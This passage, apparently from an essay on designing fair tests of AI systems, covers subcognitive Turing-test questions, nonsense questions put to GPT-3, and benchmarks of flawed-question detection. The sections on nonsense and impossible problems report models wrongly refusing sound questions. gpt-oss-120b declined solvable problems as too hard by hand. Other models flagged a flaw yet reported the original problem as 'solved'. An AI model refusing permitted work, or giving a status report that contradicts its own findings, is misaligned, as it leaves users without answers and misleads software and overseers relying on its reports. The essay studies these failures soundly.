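3. An interrogator can put these questions to a sample of people beforehand, then pick as the human whichever witness comes closer to their average answers.
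4. A machine can't give humanlike answers unless it has experienced the world as people do, because nobody could list all the associations and program them in.
5. No rule can exclude subcognitive questions, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems or analogies rely on the same associations.
6. Intelligence in general doesn't require the human set of associations.

French concluded from the first five premises that a good interrogator can identify any machine that hasn't lived a human life. If the sixth premise is also true, failing the test doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence. French accepted, though, that a machine that passed would be intelligent.

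In one of his examples, witnesses rate invented names from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, partly because it recalls "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" is a plausible name for a child's teddy bear because it recalls "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". In another example, witnesses judge how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. Anyone who jumped into a pile of leaves as a child can answer, although no dictionary definition of leaves mentions hiding.

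The fourth premise has held up worst. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney's (2001) reply to French, used a search engine to gather statistics from a very large collection of text, and showed that a program without a body could answer a sample of French's questions appropriately. People write about leaves and teddy bears, so text reflects their associations with them. Language models learn from far more text than Turney used, and some have won the San Diego imitation games without any childhood experience. But the interrogators in those games had no polled answers to compare with, so they didn't run the test French described.

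French's scoring rule also has a weakness that can help a machine. Suppose people rate dry leaves at 4 on average, but most individuals say 2 or 6. A machine that has learned the average and answers 4 will be closer to the average than the human witness, so the interrogator will pick the machine as the human. To avoid this, the interrogator would have to check whether a witness's answers differ from the average as much as a real person's do.

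In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French still held that the test was too hard for any machine that wasn't a "carbon copy of ourselves". Even if he was wrong about what machines can learn from text, his sixth premise matters for fairness. A question about "Flugly" is a fair test of the claim that nobody can tell the chatbot from a person, but not of the claim that the chatbot gives correct doses. The fifth premise is no obstacle to testing the second claim, because a test of medical advice doesn't need jokes or poems.

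### What a system does and what it can do

A relevant question can also be unfair if something unrelated to the ability under test interferes with the answer. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on one occasion, from *competence*, what they can do under suitable conditions. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the subject, and a student who doesn't know it may pass by cheating.

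Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to machines. He compared them with babies, who drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, though it can look as if they don't know that things fall. A test that doesn't depend on their hands shows that they do expect things to fall. When psychologists show them an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

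Firestone suggested three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- *Give the machine human limits.* A program that reads every pixel exactly can detect patterns too faint for the human eye, so researchers can make it view pictures through a simulated retina.
- *Give people the machine's limits.* One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
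- *Adapt the task to each.* When researchers tested how small a piece of a picture people and programs could recognise, the programs behaved much more like people once the pieces were ones that suited the programs.

Fair conditions don't always remove a difference in performance. In the 1970s, researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, but he still didn't learn its grammar. Firestone's example for machines is a study in which nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when classifying two shapes as the same or different, a task people find trivial. None of his three adjustments seemed likely to explain that failure.

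A comparison of people and language models on grammar shows how much instructions can matter. In "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that Andrew Lampinen noticed a difference in the tests: the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

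The instructions had therefore caused much of the apparent difference in ability. Millière and Rathkopf list other causes of misleading failures. A model may be able to tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one but do badly when it has to answer "1" or "2", or it may need to write out its working before it can solve a problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both crediting a model with human abilities too readily and denying that it has an ability because it doesn't show that ability in a human way.

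The distinction can also become an excuse, because a defender can blame any failure on the prompt. To make that claim convincing, the defender should name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and show that the model then succeeds. Even then, the original failure may count. Lampinen's result is about what models can do, but a hospital needs to know how the chatbot will respond to patients, who don't put worked examples in their questions.

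### The nonsense questions put to GPT-3

Both sides of this problem appeared in an argument about GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, with little of the later training that makes a chatbot respond to instructions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) began each session with five ordinary factual questions and their answers, then asked his own. GPT-3 answered many sensibly, but it also said that his foot had two eyes, that the sun had one, and that "you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle". Lacker advised judges in a Turing test to ask some nonsense questions. He also warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically, and noted that his own prompt included no examples of nonsense.

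Two years later, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tried similar questions. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* includes nine of them. GPT-3 gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt and said that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

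Others replied that nobody had told GPT-3 it could reject a question. Soon after Lacker's post, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an instruction to answer normal questions and respond to nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of this prompt, with which GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022), Sejnowski told the model to reply "Nonsense" where appropriate. It did so for two of Hofstadter's questions and still correctly named the host of the 1992 Olympics.

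However, a system can easily reject nonsense if it rejects sensible questions too. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, GPT-3 also rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions, mostly ones it couldn't have known the answer to, such as what was in the questioner's pocket. It did much worse on sensible questions rewritten to resemble the nonsense examples in the prompt, wrongly rejecting 6 of 8. For instance, one nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

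Even a modest rate of wrong rejections would matter in ordinary use. Leaving out the unknowable and rewritten questions, GPT-3 rejected 2 of 26 sensible questions, or 8 per cent. If one question in a hundred is nonsense, 1,000 questions will include 10 nonsensical ones and 990 sensible ones. GPT-3 would reject about 9 of the nonsensical questions and about 76 of the sensible ones, so roughly nine in ten of its rejections would be mistakes.

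The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) added a third option, "I don't know", to the prompt and published every question he tried with it. GPT-3 labelled as nonsense a question about whether any Dutch landscape paintings were within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's licence. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but wasn't reliable.

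A comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post that defended the model, explains why the instruction made the task easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a system needs strong evidence before it treats a question as nonsense. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and rejects a question at 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence.

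The odds that the questioner is asking nonsense have to rise from 1:9,999 to 4:1, so the question must be about 40,000 times as likely to appear if the questioner is asking nonsense as if they are sincere. If the prompt includes a warning about nonsense that raises the starting probability to one third, the odds start at 1:2, and the question only has to be 8 times as likely. An unusual pair of words might be enough evidence for that, even if the chatbot understands nothing about bridges or Egypt.

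The critics showed that GPT-3 would answer absurd questions as if they made sense under an ordinary prompt, which was a weakness for anyone who relied on its answers, but they didn't show that it was unable to tell sense from nonsense. The defenders showed that it had some ability to do so, though their prompts made the task easier and the model often rejected good questions. Hofstadter didn't publish the prompt he and Bender had used, so readers couldn't tell how much it had encouraged GPT-3 to treat absurd questions as sensible.

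Some of the questions were less absurd than they looked. Hofstadter's first question asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and another comment on the same post points out that an asylum seeker walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes odd sentences that make sense in the right context from pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", that makes sense in no context. A test that treats the first kind as nonsense will penalise a system for finding a sensible reading.

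### How current models handle flawed questions

Newer models can often reject nonsense without a hint, but they differ greatly. BullshitBench v2, a test by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a service that compares AI models, reports that models up to early 2026 clearly rejected between 2 and 91 per cent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48 per cent. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made some families of models worse.

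All 100 questions in BullshitBench v2 are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* objects that the benchmark also mixes detecting nonsense with a style of reply, because it gives the most credit for clearly refusing to engage. A model that points out the problem and then tries to help scores lower.

A more recent experiment avoids the first problem by pairing each flawed question with a sound one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems, each consisting of a solvable problem and a version changed to make it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version, a gauge shows the end moving down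 by 2.84 millimetres. The prompt didn't warn of flaws, though every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. The possible versions of the problems revealed a different fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open model. It rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 possible ones, and the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

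Three other recent models together missed 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved". Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the reply is used. An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the warning, but software that checks only the status will miss it.

Yang and Wang also tested part of the GPT-3 argument under controlled conditions. They retested four models, replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer sound ones. Allowing a model to reject questions can make it reject too many or distract it from the task, so a test needs sound questions as well as flawed ones.

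### The conditions of a fair test

These cases suggest six conditions for a fair test, though each is open to a serious objection.

Testers should state the claim under test before they begin, because it determines which failures count. If the claim is that "patients who ask this chatbot about a dose will get the right one in 99 per cent of conversations", a wrong dose given in reply to a misspelled question counts, but a mistake about the taste of coffee doesn't. A developer may choose a claim the system is sure to meet, such as one that covers only correctly spelled questions, so the people who will rely on the result should help choose the claim. Testers should also report serious failures outside the claim, even if those don't affect the verdict.

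*Equal instructions* prevent the mistake that Lampinen found. But the same words help some test-takers more than others, since an adult who has sat many exams can guess what a vague instruction means. Helpful instructions can also hide a failure that users will meet. Testers can deal with both problems by running the test with and without the extra help and publishing both scores. The difference shows how much the system depends on a good prompt.

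A *human baseline* shows whether a failure is unusual. Without one, testers tend to compare the machine with an ideal person who never makes mistakes. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. People contradicted themselves about three times in a PICon interrogation. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière argues that if human performance is close to human competence, testers should also count people's errors under matched conditions.

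A baseline can also be too low. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study in which raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions to be good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of answers by physicians on Reddit. The result is weak evidence of how ChatGPT compares with a physician in a clinic. A report should therefore state who the people were, how much time they had and what they stood to gain. For some claims, matching human performance isn't enough. If nurses make a certain calculation error once in a hundred times, a hospital may reasonably expect software to make it far less often.

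Declaring the question budget lets readers judge how hard the interrogators had to work. Fifty questions are enough to catch even a careful person in a mistake fairly often. But attackers outside the test don't keep to a budget, and a system that survives 200 questions may fail on the next one. Reporting how the number of failures grew with the number of questions is therefore more useful than reporting only the final total.

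*Reporting all attempts* matters because a critic may publish only the silliest answers and a defender only the prompt that worked best. Suppose a defender tries ten prompts, each on 15 new questions of the same kind, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt is used. The chance that at least one prompt will score 11 or more is still 46 per cent. Selective attention may partly explain why experts disagreed so strongly about GPT-3. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that he had been more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Hofstadter, Davis and two others had been more impressed by its blunders.

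Publishing every attempt gives attackers methods that work and lets developers fix individual questions without fixing the underlying weakness. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raises a suspicion of similar fixes, prompted by the news that OpenAI employed about 40 people to label data, and retests questions that GPT-3 had failed earlier. Testers can publish the number of attempts and failures at once and leave the transcripts with an independent body until the dangerous ones are safe to release. They can also register their plan in advance, so that others can check whether they changed it. Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI, lists a protocol called PREP-Eval that includes this step.

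Finally, *graders shouldn't know which system they are grading*, because they may be kinder to one they admire. Hiding the name may not be enough, since the physicians who compared ChatGPT with a hospital's drug information centre recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time. An editor could rewrite all the answers in one style, but that might remove an error or a confusing phrase that should count. It is simpler to ask graders which system they think wrote each answer. The blinding worked if their guesses are no better than chance, but the grades may be biased if they are often right.

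### When judges take people for machines

In an imitation game, the human baseline includes how often judges mistake people for machines. Researchers call this mistake the *confederate effect*, after the confederates, the hidden humans who compete with the programs. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, two judges rated the female confederate "definitely a machine" and two gave the male confederate the same rating, including one judge who gave it to both.

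A suspicious judge can catch many machines simply by accusing nearly everyone. Suppose that two judges each question 100 people and 100 machines:

| Judge | Machines caught | People called machines | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90 | 40 | 75% |
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 75% |

If the organisers count only the machines caught, the suspicious judge looks much better. But that judge's verdicts of "machine" are right only 90 times in 130 (69 per cent), while the cautious judge's are right 60 times in 70 (86 per cent). The difference matters more where machines are rare. If only one witness in ten is a machine, the figures fall to 20 and 40 per cent respectively.

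False alarms of this kind are unfair to both programs and people. A program that answers exactly like a person will still often fail in front of the suspicious judge, and a website that used that judge to remove bots would also remove 40 per cent of its real users. The ELIZA control in the San Diego games couldn't reveal this problem, because only human witnesses can show whether judges recognise people.

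Even judges with no bias can give a misleading result if there are too few of them. Suppose a machine fools each judge 30 per cent of the time, the figure usually taken from Turing's forecast, and their verdicts are independent. Its chance of fooling at least two out of three is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216.

A machine that judges recognise 70 per cent of the time will fool a majority of a three-judge panel in about 22 per cent of trials. If it gets three trials, with new judges each time, it has a 52 per cent chance of fooling at least one panel. The Kurzweil–Kapor wager also uses panels of three, but its ranking condition makes it harder to pass by luck.

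More judges reduce the role of luck. The machine would win a majority of nine judges 10 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 judges less than 3 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the verdicts are independent. If all three judges have read the same advice about how to spot a chatbot, they may make the same mistakes. If they always agree, the panel is no better than one judge, and the machine wins 30 per cent of the time.

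### How far to trust the graders

Most other tests need graders to decide whether an answer was a failure. If failures are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can produce a misleading count. Let f be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the grader detects, and w the share of good answers that the grader wrongly marks as failures. Then

recorded failure rate = f × d + (1 − f) × w.

Suppose a grader detects 90 per cent of failures and wrongly marks 5 per cent of good answers as failures. A system that fails 2 per cent of the time has a recorded failure rate of 6.7 per cent, and almost three quarters of its recorded failures are good answers. A system that fails 4 per cent of the time has a recorded rate of 8.4 per cent. The second system fails twice as often, but its recorded rate is only about a quarter higher.

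Testers who know d and w can correct the result:

f = (recorded failure rate − w) / (d − w).

For the first system, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2 per cent. To estimate d and w, reliable people have to check a sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it failed.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians often disagree when they grade medical answers, so a single human grader isn't a dependable standard either. Automated graders are more consistent in some tasks. In Yang and Wang's experiment, two AI graders sorted 232 missed flaws into three classes without being told which model had written each reply, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). But no human checked their classifications, and two AI graders may agree because they make the same mistakes. For the main scores, Yang and Wang used an ordinary program that compared each answer with a verified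 key.

The three AI judges in BullshitBench v2 agree about 80 per cent of the time, but that figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ranked first. This is a good reason to have people grade a sample, though it doesn't prove bias.

Graders can also be consistently wrong because the official answer is wrong. Yang and Wang cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, that revised almost half of its questions. A system that answers such a question correctly may be marked wrong. Yang and Wang avoided this by solving each of their own problems with two independent methods and requiring the results to agree to one part in a million. Few conversational questions allow such a check, but a second expert can at least answer them without seeing the official answer.

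### Should machines have to resemble people?

All of these precautions could make an imitation game fairer without making it useful. In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published an article in Science, *The next Turing tests*, that objects to human likeness as the standard. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by a Cambridge research centre, they argue that the old test still shapes how people think about AI, even though researchers largely stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago. They propose three other standpoints:

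- *Diversity*: whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of how far it has climbed towards human level.
- *Partnership*: whether working with the system makes people more capable or leads them to rely on it too much and lose skills.
- *Systemicity*: whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, including people who don't use it themselves.

Adversarial testing suits the first standpoint well, since an interrogator can look for the weaknesses that matter in one role. A chatbot that can't discuss the taste of coffee may still be suitable for a pharmacy. The second standpoint requires studies of people using the system, such as the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, and some would have to last years. Interrogating a chatbot can't settle the third, because effects on society don't appear in a transcript.

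These standpoints are harder to turn into a verdict than Turing's game, whose result nobody can easily redefine afterwards. People may disagree about which skills are worth keeping or what benefits society, and a developer could choose whichever measure favours its product.

The objection also doesn't rule out comparing machines with people. A hospital can use physicians' error rates to judge whether a chatbot's errors are unusual without wanting it to sound like a physician. Human likeness is the right standard only when the claim is about imitation. Researchers who want to replace survey participants with simulated people, for example, would have good reason to ask French's question about the teddy bear.
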